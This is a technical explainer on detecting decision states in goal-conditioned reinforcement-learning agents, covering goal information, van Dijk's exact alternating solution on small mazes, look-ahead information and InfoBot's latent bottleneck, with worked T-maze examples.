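# Goal-conditioned information bottlenecks and the detection of decision states in reinforcement-learning agents

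## What a decision state is

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers often train one agent for many goals, giving it a goal at the start of each episode (one run from start to finish) and rewarding it for reaching that goal. In many situations, the agent does the same thing whatever its goal. Its decision states are the situations where a different goal would lead to a different action. Researchers find them by measuring how much the agent's action depends on its goal in each situation it meets.

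In a T-shaped maze, an agent starts at the foot of the stem, and the goal is at the left or right end of the bar. A fair coin flip before each episode decides which, and the agent knows the result from its first step. Both possible goals lie past the top of the stem, so the agent walks up it either way. The result doesn't affect its actions until it reaches the junction and has to turn. If the stem is five cells long and each arm of the bar is three, with the goal in the last cell, the best route takes eight moves: five up the stem to the junction, one out of the junction and two along the arm.

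### The quantities, worked out on the T

A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, here the cell it stands in, so the maze has twelve states. An *action* is a move the agent can make, which here is up, down, left or right. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. In *What do You Want to do Today?*, Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) gave their maze-walking agent a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, and multiplied the reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. In the T maze, the eight-move route is therefore worth about 0.48, and a ten-move route, with one wrong step and its correction, about 0.39.

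A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy that depends only on the agent's cell will turn the wrong way at the junction half the time. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, gives the similar example of someone who walks into a kitchen and cannot tell from the room alone whether to make tea or a sandwich, because that depends on whether they are thirsty or hungry. A *goal-conditioned policy*, written π(a|s,g), also takes the goal g as an input. For a perfect agent on the T, π(left | junction, goal on the left) = 1. The walls and the effects of each move are the same for every goal, and only the reward changes.

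The *default policy*, written π₀(a|s), is the agent's policy in a state, averaged over its goals. On the stem, both goals lead to the same move, so the default is up with probability 1. At the junction, it is left or right with equal probability. The agent never acts on this average. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it the base policy in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) and liken it to a habit, the behaviour of an agent that does not know its goal.

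*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another. Goal information is the mutual information between goal and action in a single state:

I(A;G|S=s) = H(A|S=s) − H(A|S=s,G)

At the junction, an observer who does not know the goal has 1 bit of uncertainty about which way the agent will turn, and an observer who knows the goal has none, so the goal information there is 1 bit. On the stem, both observers are certain of the agent's next move, so the goal information is 0 bits.

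*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. When the goal is on the left, the policy at the junction gives turning left a probability of 1 and the default gives it ½, so the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. On the stem, the policy and the default are the same, so the divergence is 0. The average of this divergence over goals equals the goal information. Strouse and colleagues and *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) both use this identity because an agent can compute a KL divergence at every step.

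| Cells | Goal on the left | Goal on the right | Default policy | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem (five cells) | up | up | up | 0 bits |
| Junction | left | right | left ½, right ½ | 1 bit |
| Left arm | left | never here | left | 0 bits |
| Right arm | never here | right | right | 0 bits |

A real agent makes mistakes. If it turns the right way only nine times in ten, goal information at the junction falls to about 0.53 bits, because the turn no longer reliably indicates the goal. As van Dijk points out, goal information in a state also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so with four moves it is at most 2 bits. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely goals in a maze takes about 10 bits, so most of that information has no bearing on any one move.

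The scores in the table weight each goal by how often the agent arrives in the cell with that goal. The arms of the T score 0 because only an agent heading for the left end ever enters the left arm, and likewise for the right. The agent's action there still depends on its goal, since an agent placed in the left arm with the other goal would turn around and walk back. The default policy that Goyal and colleagues define weights the goals the same way in every state, which would give the left arm a score of 1 bit, like the junction.

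Averaging the goal information over the states the agent visits gives I(A;G|S), a single figure for the whole task. On the T it is an eighth of a bit, since one move in eight depends on the goal. An agent whose goal slightly influenced every move could have the same average. Only the state-by-state figures, called the goal-information profile, distinguish the two agents.

### What counts as a decision state

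Goyal and colleagues call a state a "decision state" when the agent's goal makes it depart from its default policy, so that goal information is high. The measure is continuous, so what counts as high is a matter of judgement.

The definition describes what a particular agent does, and an agent can use its goal even where doing so doesn't increase its reward. If a pillar stands halfway up the stem, and passing it on either side takes the same number of steps, an agent might pass on the left when its goal is on the left and on the right when its goal is on the right. Its profile then has 1 bit at the pillar and another at the junction. The bit at the pillar is unnecessary, because an agent that always passed on the left would earn the same reward. Necessary goal information, the least that a given level of reward requires, is 0 at the pillar and 1 bit at the junction.

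This is why the methods penalize the use of goal information. An agent that loses a little reward for every bit it uses has no reason to keep the habit at the pillar, but at the junction the information gains it more reward than it loses, as long as the penalty is small. *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) includes this penalty in its definition of decision states, which are those where the information stays high even though training pushes it down.

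An agent can also have a goal and make little use of it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies the same quantity under the name action-goal mutual information. Its policies learn from recordings by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state reached later in a recording as though it had been the goal all along. The further ahead that state lies, the less it can reveal about the first action. For example, a robot can move three objects into place in up to six orders, and the finished arrangement does not show which object went first. Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained policies on a chain of optimal, nearby subgoals from a planner, so that the test was equally hard for all of them. Policies trained by plain imitation did much worse if their training goals had been distant, because training had given them little reason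 to use the goal in their input.

### Decision states and bottleneck states

Long before the term "decision state" was used, researchers trying to divide long tasks into shorter ones looked for bottleneck states, which many successful paths pass through. The usual example is a doorway. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, offered an early method for finding such states automatically. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2004), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, search the layout of the environment for two regions with few steps leading from one to the other, nearly all of them through a handful of states. They use these states as subgoals and call them access states. They see the definition's independence from reward as its strength, because reaching the doorway helps with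 whatever the agent has to do in the next room.

Goyal and colleagues use the T-maze to argue against this whole family of definitions. They argue that every cell of the T is a bottleneck state, so the label doesn't pick out the junction, which is the only decision state. This is fair for the looser senses of "bottleneck", because every successful path runs through every cell of the stem, and because the corridors are one cell wide, blocking any cell except the ends cuts the maze in two. The argument has less force against Şimşek and colleagues, whose access states lie between two densely connected regions, which a corridor doesn't have. To limit false positives, their algorithm also examines many short samples of the agent's recent movements and accepts a state only if it appears on a boundary often enough. The threshold in their main experiment was more than one sample in ten, which corridor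 cells might still meet.

The stronger reason for distinguishing bottlenecks from decision states is that each can occur without the other. The stem of a T-maze is a bottleneck, but the agent has no decision to make there. In a wide hall with exits on every side, the middle can be a decision state even though few paths cross any one cell of it. Even doorways are poor candidates for decision states. In a six-room grid world, van Dijk and colleagues found that doorways often had less goal information than the cells beside them, since only two moves are useful in a doorway.

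The taxi problem that Şimşek and colleagues used as a test shows the difference outside a plain maze. A taxi on a five-by-five grid has to fetch a passenger and drive to one of four destinations. With the destination as the goal, goal information is zero until the pick-up, even on the two squares where the grid narrows, because the best moves are the same for all four destinations. Once the passenger is in the taxi, the next move depends on the destination. Their algorithm found about 30 subgoals per run, of which 52% were pick-ups and 12% were the narrow squares. It does not take the goal into account, so it cannot detect that a narrow square matters differently before and after the pick-up.

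### Where the idea came from, and why anyone wants it

Van Dijk and colleagues studied goal information for a biological reason. Nervous systems use a lot of energy (the retina of a resting blowfly uses about a tenth of the animal's total), so the researchers assumed that an organism uses no more information about its goal than it needs. They calculated the least goal information with which a simulated agent could reach a given level of reward, examined how it varied across states, and described the states where it peaked as necessary decision points. An agent that limits its goal information in this way does what suits most of its goals until it has to choose between them.

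Van Dijk and colleagues also distinguished states where the agent uses goal information from states where it uses *new* goal information, which had no influence on its earlier moves. They called only the second kind subgoals, a distinction that later work mostly dropped. A bee flying out to feed has to consider only which patch of flowers it is heading for, and the individual flowers start to matter when it arrives. An agent that crosses a room towards one of two doors may depend on its goal at several cells in a row, but it uses the same bit each time. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (Van Dijk and Polani, 2011) built *options* from these transition states, which are ready-made courses of action that the agent can start as if they were single moves. On the simple T the distinction makes no difference, because the bit used at the junction is also new there.

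Versions for deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, date from 2018. Strouse and colleagues wanted an agent, Alice, to reveal or hide her goal from an observer, Bob, without any model of Bob. They added goal information to her reward, with a positive sign if Bob was a friend and a negative sign if he was a rival. If her goal information is zero throughout, Bob cannot guess her goal from her actions better than chance. Goyal and colleagues also penalized goal information, but they did so to make a network fall back on habits that carry over to new mazes. Their paper made "decision states" a standard term. Modhe and colleagues removed the external goal. Their agent draws an arbitrary internal label at the start of each episode and learns to end up in a different place for each label. The states where the label strongly affects the action serve as subgoals.

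Most of these researchers want subgoals that are useful for more than one task. Modhe and colleagues give the example of adding salt, which is a step in cooking many dishes. The other main motivation is exploration. When reward comes only at the end of a task, an agent that moves at random may never find it. Goyal and colleagues argue that the agent does better to head for places where paths to different goals split and try the branches from there. An agent that has learned which moves work for all goals should also need less relearning in a new maze.

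The profile is also useful for inspecting an agent, since it shows where the agent's behaviour depends on its goal. With goals weighted as in the table, a zero means only that the agent acts the same way for every goal the researcher chose that brings it to that state. The profile is zero in the left arm of the T because the goal on the right, which would change the move, never brings the agent there. It is also zero on the stem, although the agent there is heading for a goal, because any purpose that all the goals share is part of the default policy and doesn't appear in the profile.

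### The order of the work

Finding decision states and putting them to use goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose the goals and how often each one comes up, and compute the least goal information that each state requires. In a small maze a computer can do this exactly.
2. In a larger task, train a neural network under a penalty on goal information, so that it learns to draw on the goal only where that earns enough reward.
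3. Decide on the kind of restriction and its strength. A penalty is one of several, and too strong a restriction costs the agent reward.
4. Read the goal information of each state from the trained network, and check it, for instance by swapping the goal in a supposed decision state to see whether the action changes.
5. Use the states to help an agent in new environments, through transfer or exploration.
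6. Make the same measurement on an agent that somebody trained without any penalty, where idle bits like the one at the pillar may be common.
7. Work out whether the states with high goal information are the ones where the agent's objective steers what it does.

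## Computing a goal-information profile exactly in a small maze

If a maze is small enough to write out as a table of cells, moves and rewards, a computer can work out the least goal information that each cell requires, with no neural network and no trial and error. Van Dijk and colleagues posed the calculation as a trade between information and reward. Among all goal-conditioned policies, they looked for the one that minimizes

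I(G;A|S) − β E[U(S,G,A)]

The first term is goal information averaged over states. The *utility* U(s,g,a) is the expected reward, discounted for delay, when an agent with goal g takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. E is the average over states, goals and actions. The number β sets the weight of reward relative to information. When β is very large, the solution is the policy that uses the least goal information among those with the highest reward, and when β is small, the agent gives up some reward to use less information. Researchers who train neural networks usually multiply the information term by β instead, so a large β penalizes information more heavily.

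### The alternating solution

The policy, the default policy and the utilities all depend on one another, so the computer guesses all three and improves them in turn.

1. Start with every action equally likely and every utility at zero.
2. Average the current policy over goals to get the default in each state: π₀(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g).
3. Set the new policy to π(a|s,g) = π₀(a|s) exp(β U(s,g,a)) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
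4. Recompute each utility as the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the average utility of the agent's next move.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the policy and the utilities stop changing.

Step 3 shifts the agent's default policy in each state towards actions with higher utility for the current goal. With the default and the utilities fixed, each pair of state and goal is a separate problem of minimizing KL(π‖π₀) minus β times the average utility. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(π/π₀) = βU plus a constant, which is step 3 in another form. (Van Dijk's thesis has a minus sign in the exponent of the goal-information version. This is a slip, because the derivative printed just before it gives a plus, and a minus would favour the worst action.) Step 2 is also a minimization, because the average of the policies over goals is the default that minimizes the average of KL(π‖π₀) over goals.

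Information theorists use the same alternating procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, to find the least information a channel must carry to keep its errors below a given level. In their problem the penalty for each error is fixed, but an agent's utilities change with its policy, so the procedure needs step 4. With that step, it is no longer guaranteed to converge to the best answer. Van Dijk had no proof of convergence but found that it converged well in practice. The calculation is exact in that it uses no sampling and no neural network.

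### Working through single states

A junction has two equally likely goals. The correct turn has a utility of 1 and the wrong turn has a utility of 0. By symmetry, the default policy turns left or right with equal probability, so step 3 gives the correct turn a probability of e^β / (e^β + 1).

| β | Correct turns | Goal information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
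| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 bits |

At β = 2 the agent gets a better combined score by making some mistakes than by making none. The exponential formula measures information in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. Always turning the correct way requires 0.69 nats and has a utility of 1, so it scores 0.69 − 2 × 1 = −1.31. Ignoring the goal scores −1. The 88% policy scores 0.33 − 1.76 = −1.43, the lowest and therefore the best of the three. The table also shows that the last part of the information adds the least utility, since a little under half a bit is enough for the agent to get 88% of the available utility.

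The agent's choice depends only on the difference between the two utilities, because adding the same amount to both cancels out in Z. In the T maze with three-cell arms, the agent at the junction is three moves from its goal, so the correct turn is worth 0.81. A wrong turn adds two moves and is worth about 0.66. With a difference of 0.15, β has to be about 13 before the agent turns correctly 88% of the time. At β = 2 it would turn correctly 58% of the time and use less than 0.02 bits, even if all its later moves were perfect. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

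The procedure also removes the unnecessary bit at the pillar halfway up the stem in one round. Suppose the agent initially passes the pillar on the side of its goal, so its default there is to choose each side with probability 1/2. Both sides have the same utility, so step 3 leaves the default unchanged, and the new policy matches it for both goals.

Other cases take longer. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a state where going north works for every goal and going east works for only some, so an agent can always go north and ignore its goal. Suppose there are two goals, north has a utility of 1 for both, and east has a utility of 1 for the first goal and 0 for the second. Take β = 5 and a default that starts at half and half. In the first round, an agent with the first goal has no reason to prefer either move, so it goes east half the time, while an agent with the second goal almost never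 does. The default for east falls to 25%. In the next round, the agent with the first goal follows this default, which lowers the default to 13%, then 6%, and so on towards zero. Goal information also falls, from 0.29 bits after one round to 0.13 after two. The agent with the first goal loses no utility by giving up east, but it does so only because each round's behaviour sets the default for the next.

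### The six-room maze

Van Dijk and colleagues ran the calculation on a grid of six rooms joined by doorways. The agent moves north, east, south or west, and a move into a wall has no effect. Every free cell in the rooms is equally likely to be the goal, the reward is 1 on arrival, and the discount is 0.9. By varying β, they traced the highest utility the agent could reach for each amount of goal information. Utility rose steadily with information, and the agent reached close to 90% of the maximum with half the information the best policy needed.

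This figure applies when only goal information is penalized. The agent also needs information about its position, and the researchers penalized that too, with a weight that sets which of the two is penalized more. Van Dijk found that the weight doesn't matter for the best possible reward, because both amounts are necessary. Below the best reward, an agent can partly make up for knowing less about its goal by using more information about its position, and the reverse. The goal information such an agent needs therefore depends on the weight.

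Van Dijk did the same calculation for a larger maze with nearly 700 possible goals and a reward of −1 for every step before arrival. Identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, and the best policy needs an average of 1.06 bits of goal information per move. When several routes are equally good, minimizing goal information makes the agent's routes to different goals as similar as possible. The agent in this maze spent much of its time in cells directly in line with a doorway, a pattern van Dijk calls ritualised behaviour.

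At the highest reward, goal information in the six-room maze is higher in the middle than at the edges. An empty room of five cells by five shows why. At this reward, step 3 simplifies. The agent chooses among its equally good moves in proportion to the default, and the goal information is −log₂ of the total probability that the default gives to those moves. An agent in a corner has 24 possible goals. For 16 of them, both moves out of the corner are equally good, so the goal information is zero. The other eight lie straight along a wall and need one particular move, to which the default gives a probability of ½, so they require 1 bit each. The average is a third of a bit. At the centre of the room, the default gives each direction a probability of ¼. The 16 diagonal goals require 1 bit each and the eight in a straight line require 2, for an average of 1.33 bits. The average for the cell in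 the middle of a wall is 0.70 bits.

On top of this gradient, van Dijk and colleagues found local peaks in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away from them. The most notable were at crossing points, cells where the routes to different doorways meet. The agent's paths tended to run from one peak to the next. The researchers explain the peaks by the agent putting off its choice of route. If the goal may be in either of two rooms, the agent heads for neither until it reaches the crossing point, where it has to choose. They compare this with least-commitment planning, in which a program delays each choice until it has to make it. If its goal changed halfway, such an agent would also often already be on a good route, and its moves reveal little about its goal to an observer.

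Postponing a choice can be dangerous, as when a driver turns the wheel at the last moment at high speed. The researchers argue that the reward should include this danger, so that a late turn earns less and the minimization no longer favours it.

### Which goals to average over

Step 2 averages over p(g|s), the probability of each goal given that the agent is in state s. Averaging instead over p(g), the probability of each goal before the episode starts, would change the score of the left arm of the T from 0 bits to 1 bit.

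The two scores are related by an identity that holds for any distribution q over actions that somebody might use as the default:

Σ p(g|s) KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ q) = I(A;G|S=s) + KL(π₀(·|s) ‖ q)

The proof splits log(π/q) into log(π/π₀) + log(π₀/q) and averages each part over goals and actions. The first average is the goal information, and the second is the KL divergence between the two defaults. A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is at least as large as the goal information. The two are equal only when q is π₀, the average over the goals that actually bring the agent to the state. In the left arm, π₀ goes left with probability 1, while the p(g) average, used as q, goes left with probability ½, so the goal information is 0 and the extra term is 1 bit.

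Goyal and colleagues compute the default policy by weighting goals by p(g) in every state, and they treat the average divergence from that default as equal to the goal information. In general, this divergence is only an upper bound. On the T, the agent makes eight moves, of which one is at the junction and two are in an arm. The goal information is 1 bit per episode, but the divergence from the p(g) default is 3 bits, 1 bit for the junction move and 1 bit for each arm move. A training penalty on the divergence still limits goal information because the divergence is an upper bound on it. But using the divergence to find where the agent uses its goal would mark every cell of the arms as a decision state.

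Both averages are valid. The p(g|s) average measures how much the goal affects the moves the agent actually makes, and the p(g) average measures whether the agent would move differently if its goal were swapped. Anyone comparing two profiles needs to know which average each one uses, because the two differ mostly after the agent has committed to a route, when p(g|s) scores fall.

The p(g|s) average also depends on where episodes start and how often the agent goes wrong. If the agent takes the correct turn only 88% of the time, 12% of the agents that enter the left arm are there by mistake. If these agents always turn back, the junction has 0.47 bits of goal information, and the first cell of the arm has 0.53 bits when the agent first arrives. The two add up to the 1 bit that the goal contains, because the agent uses in the arm the goal information it did not use at the junction. Letting episodes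 start in any cell has a similar effect, because some agents then begin in the left arm with the goal on the right.

Two explanations of the low scores in the outer cells rest on different weightings. Van Dijk and colleagues wrote that most goals lie in one direction from a remote cell, which suits p(g) because it concerns all goals. In the thesis, van Dijk considered only the goals that bring the agent to an outer cell, which suits p(g|s). Most of those goals are themselves in the outer region, so the agent rarely has to turn back inwards. The algorithm in the thesis, written out for information about the state, gives every state the same weight throughout. If every goal is also equally likely in every state, p(g|s) equals p(g), and the left arm of the T would score 1 bit.

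### Total and new goal information

The profile so far counts all the goal information in each cell. The new part is the drop in an observer's uncertainty about the goal when the agent makes its next move, for an observer who has watched the walk up to that point:

I(G;A_t | history, s_t) = H(G | history, s_t) − H(G | history, s_t, A_t)

An agent that passes the pillar on the side of its goal reveals the goal before it reaches the junction. The junction still has 1 bit of total goal information, because the agent's turn depends on its goal as much as before, but it has 0 bits of new goal information. Once the minimization removes the habit of passing the pillar on the goal's side, the 1 bit at the junction is new information.

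Van Dijk estimated new goal information by simulating walks. The program starts by giving every goal the same probability. After each move, it multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that an agent with that goal would have made that move in that cell, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The cell's new goal information is the fall in entropy at the latest move, averaged over many walks.

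In the six-room maze, van Dijk and colleagues averaged the new goal information over walks of up to five steps and found pairs of cells with similar total goal information but different amounts of new information. Two cells had nearly the same total, the highest in the maze, but the one in front of a doorway had clearly more new information. In another pair with equal totals, the agent at one cell was mostly reusing information it had already needed on the way. Every cell with a lot of new information also had a high total, but not every cell with a high total had a lot of new information. The largest amounts of new information were at doorways and corners. An agent heading to another room needs to know only that its goal is not in the current room and which doorway to take. Once it has gone through, it needs to know where the goal is in the new room.

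Van Dijk later added the opposite quantity, the old goal information that guided earlier moves but is irrelevant to the present one. It too was high around doorways, because the choice of doorway stops mattering once the agent is through. Only the new information peaked at the crossing points between doorways, where the agent takes on more information about its goal but cannot drop any. Doorways and crossing points are thus different kinds of subgoal, which the total profile alone would not distinguish.

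A search for bottleneck states would find the same doorways. For Van Dijk and colleagues, the advantage of their own definition was that it assumes only that the agent uses information sparingly, and nothing about what a useful subgoal looks like on the map.

The options that van Dijk and Polani built from transition states in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* follow the framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999). An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a stopping condition, which the subgoal supplies. On the T, one option would start anywhere on the stem, go up, and stop at the junction, and two more would lead from the junction to the ends of the bar. The agent can run the first option without consulting its goal, and has to consult it only once, to choose between the other two. Stopping at cells where it only reuses old information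 would add choices that it has no new reason to make.

### Information costs that fall later

The alternating solution penalizes goal information separately at each state. Step 4 carries later rewards back to earlier moves, but it doesn't carry back later information penalties. Suppose that the T has two stems of the same length, and that the agent picks one at a fork. One stem has no choices in it. The other has three gates, each with a left lane and a right lane, and the agent loses reward if its lane doesn't match its goal. An agent that always takes the correct lane earns the same reward on both stems, so both moves at the fork have the same utility for both goals, and the solution has the agent choose between them at random. Half of its walks need 1 bit of goal information, for the junction, and the other half need 4 bits, for the junction and the three gates.

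Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, fixed this by adding a second running total, look-ahead information. It is the information used in the present state plus the expected information used in all later states, just as utility adds up present and future reward. Step 3 then subtracts each action's future information from β times its utility before taking the exponential. At the fork, the future information is 4 bits on the side with the gates and 1 bit on the plain stem. The 3-bit difference multiplies the odds of taking the plain stem by eight in every round, so they are 8 to 1 after the first round and 64 to 1 after the second, and the agent soon avoids the gates.

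Their experiment measured information about the agent's position in a single task rather than about its goal, but the reasoning is the same. An agent has to cross a grid 40 cells wide and 17 high, from west to east, without falling into water. It can cross on solid land or on two rows of lily pads, where half of its jumps land one cell off to the side. An attentive agent is equally fast on either, but the pads need much closer attention. The one-step method left the agent equally likely to take the northern land route or the lily pads beside it. With look-ahead, it took the land whenever it could. The average information per step fell by 25%, to 0.78 bits, with the same performance. In exchange, the agent used more information during its first five steps, when it had to make sure it got onto the right path.

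The experiment also showed a fault in the original one-step method, which treats every state as equally likely whatever the agent does. For part of the range of β the method got stuck, and its curve showed agents with more information doing worse, which can't be right because an agent can always ignore what it knows. Recomputing in every round how often the agent visits each state removed the fault. Van Dijk found that this is not always enough. In a small test with two equally short paths to the goal, the agent can follow one of them by repeating a single action, so it needs no information, but the one-step method settled on a third of a bit. Recomputing the visits helped only when the search started from the right answer, while look-ahead found the answer without such help.

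The look-ahead method's advantage over the one-step method shrank as β fell and the agent gave up more reward. At the lowest values of β, the look-ahead agent needed slightly more information than the one-step agent for the same performance. Van Dijk and Polani suspected either that the search had stopped at a local optimum or that their running total only approximates an action's real effect on later costs. The "necessary goal information" from these calculations is therefore an upper limit, and a different starting point or method may find a policy that needs less information for the same performance.

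*A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance between cells that combines the number of steps on a route with the information about its position that the agent needs along the way. The more weight the information has, the more these distances differ from those on the floor plan, because a long, simple route can be shorter in this sense than a direct, complicated one. On the floor plan, every point on a shortest path is itself reached by a shortest path. The researchers looked for routes with the same property under the combined distance, which they call infodesics. The agent can visit any cell on such a route on its way to the final goal without needing extra steps or information.

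## Training a deep agent to use less goal information

The alternating solution stores a table of probabilities, one for every combination of cell, move and goal, so it works only when the table is small. An agent that sees a patch of its surroundings as an image, or that has thousands of possible goals, needs a neural network. InfoBot, Goyal and colleagues' method, trains such a network to maximize reward minus a penalty for using goal information. It relies on two approximations and a gradient formula. The published paper has a sign error in one of the approximations and another in the gradient formula.

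### The objective

Goyal and colleagues maximize

J(θ) = E[r] − β I(A;G|S) = E[r − β KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ π₀(·|s))]

Here θ is all the weights of the network, r is the reward, and E is the average over the episodes the agent generates. The penalty weight β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of goal information. It is the reciprocal of van Dijk's β.

π₀, the agent's policy averaged over its goals, is hard to compute. The network gives the policy for one goal at a time, so averaging over 1,000 goals would take 1,000 passes through the network at each step. When goals vary continuously, like positions in a room, no finite number of passes gives the exact average. The agent may also not know how often each goal comes up.

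The direct calculation is easy when there are very few goals. Strouse and colleagues trained an agent in a five-by-five grid with two possible goals, in the top corners, and computed π₀ exactly by averaging the policies for the two goals. With a penalty weight of 0.025, the agent walked up as far as it could before turning towards its corner, and still took the fewest possible steps. For tasks with continuous actions, they suggested making both the policy and the default Gaussian (bell-curve), because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula. Goyal and colleagues also use Gaussians, but for a signal inside the network rather than for the actions.

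### Passing the goal through a latent variable

InfoBot splits the policy into two networks. The *encoder* takes the state and the goal and produces a probability distribution over a *latent variable* Z, a short list of numbers. The *decoder* takes the state and a sample of Z and produces the probabilities of the actions:

π(a|s,g) = Σ p_enc(z|s,g) p_dec(a|s,z), summed over z

The state reaches the decoder directly, but the goal reaches it only through Z. Goyal and colleagues liken the direct route to automatic behaviour in psychology, and the route through Z to controlled behaviour. A driver on the way to work turns at a familiar junction out of habit, but needs control to override that habit when going somewhere else.

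Because the goal affects the action only through Z, the action cannot contain more information about the goal than Z does:

I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S)

This is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, expand the information that Z and A together give about the goal in two ways:

I(G;Z,A|S) = I(G;Z|S) + I(G;A|Z,S) = I(G;A|S) + I(G;Z|A,S)

The term I(G;A|Z,S) is zero because, given the state, the goal affects the action only through Z. The term I(G;Z|A,S) is at least zero, so I(G;A|S) is at most I(G;Z|S). The two differ when Z contains goal information that the decoder ignores. On the stem of the T, the encoder could put the whole bit into Z while the decoder goes up whatever the goal. The penalty applies to Z, so training removes this unused bit as well.

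Modhe and colleagues, who penalize information about an arbitrary label instead of a goal, give a practical reason for the split. When they put the penalty directly on the actions, training often converged worse.

### Replacing the average over goals

The split alone doesn't remove the average over goals. The information in Z is the average of KL(p_enc(·|s,g) ‖ p(·|s)), where p(z|s) is the distribution of Z averaged over goals, and this is as hard to compute as π₀. Goyal and colleagues replace it with a distribution q that they choose themselves, called the *prior*. The identity for defaults from the previous section holds for Z as well as for actions:

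Σ p(g|s) KL(p_enc(·|s,g) ‖ q) = I(Z;G|S=s) + KL(p(·|s) ‖ q)

The left-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the information in Z, and hence on the goal information. It can be computed from the encoder's output and q without knowing how often each goal comes up, because averaging the divergence over the states and goals in the agent's own episodes gives each goal the weight p(g|s).

Equation 3 in the paper's main text has this inequality backwards. It states that the expression with q is at most I(Z;G|S), although the reason given beneath it implies the opposite. The appendix has the correct direction, as do Modhe and colleagues. The direction matters because minimizing an upper bound on the goal information limits that information, whereas a lower bound could reach zero while the agent still used its goal freely.

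In the experiments, q is a unit Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every number in Z. If the encoder produces a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence in nats is

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the numbers in Z

Suppose Z is a single number. At the junction of the T, the encoder gives it a mean of +0.89 when the goal is on the left and −0.89 when it is on the right, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The decoder turns left whenever Z is positive, which is the correct turn 97.7% of the time. The turn contains 0.84 bits of information about the goal, Z contains 0.91 bits, and the divergence from the prior is 1.16 bits. The penalty is therefore larger than the amount of goal information the agent uses, which matters later when someone measures goal information in the trained network.

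On the stem, the encoder can output the unit Gaussian for both goals without incurring a penalty. It can do the same in the arms if the agent never turns the wrong way, because the decoder's input shows which arm the agent is in, so information from Z is unnecessary.

The unit Gaussian is the same in every state, so the penalty also applies to information about the state that the encoder puts in Z. The decoder already has the state, so the agent rarely loses anything it needs. Goyal and colleagues note that q(z|s) could instead be a learned network, trained jointly with the agent. The best such network would match the average encoding in each state, which reduces KL(p(·|s) ‖ q) to zero and leaves only the gap between the goal information in Z and in the action. Learning the prior would then serve the same purpose as step 2 of the alternating solution.

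With both bounds in place, the quantity that InfoBot maximizes is

J̃(θ) = E[r − β KL(p_enc(·|s,g) ‖ q)]

It is never larger than J(θ), so raising it guarantees a minimum for the original objective.

### The gradient and its two terms

To train the network, one needs the gradient ∇J̃, the direction in which to change the weights. Write K_t for the divergence KL(p_enc(·|s_t,g) ‖ q) at step t. The weights affect J̃ in two ways: they determine how large K_t is in a given state, and they determine which states the agent reaches. For any quantity f that depends on the weights, averaged over episodes τ, the product rule gives

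∇E[f] = E[f ∇log p(τ)] + E[∇f]

The probability of an episode, p(τ), is the product of the probabilities of the goal, the starting state, each action and each response of the environment. Only the actions depend on the weights, so ∇log p(τ) is the sum of ∇log π(a_t|s_t,g) over the steps, and the agent needs no model of the maze. An action cannot change earlier rewards or penalties, so each action gets credit only for what comes after it. The update for step t is

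R̃_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t,g) − β ∇K_t, with R̃_t = Σ γ^(u−t) (r_u − β K_u), summed over u ≥ t

where γ is the discount for delay.

The direct term, −β∇K_t, trains the encoder to put less goal information into Z in the present state. The return term, which contains R̃_t, makes an action more likely if it leads to reward and less likely if it leads to states where the agent will need its goal. R̃_t also includes the present K_t, but K_t is determined before the agent chooses its action, so on average it has no effect on the choice.

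The return term plays the same role for a deep agent as look-ahead information did for the alternating solution. In the T with two stems, one plain and one with three gates, the return term can influence the choice of stem, but the direct term cannot, because the agent needs no goal information at the fork. An agent that takes the correct lane at all three gates uses 3 bits (2.08 nats) of goal information, so with β = 0.1, choosing the gated stem reduces its reward by at least 0.21 before discounting.

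The paper's second error is that it defines the modified reward as r + βK, where the objective requires r − βK. (The printed update also lacks the gradient symbol in front of log π.) Goyal and colleagues took the formula from Strouse and colleagues, where the plus sign is correct because β is negative for an agent that hides its goal. Goyal and colleagues use a positive β as a penalty, but they changed the sign only in the direct term and not in the reward. An agent trained on the printed formula would use its goal less in each state but seek out states where it needs its goal more, so at the fork it would get a bonus for the gated stem.

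Modhe and colleagues subtract the penalty. They had to re-implement InfoBot because its code was not public when they compared it with their own method, and the InfoBot paper alone does not show which sign the original experiments used.

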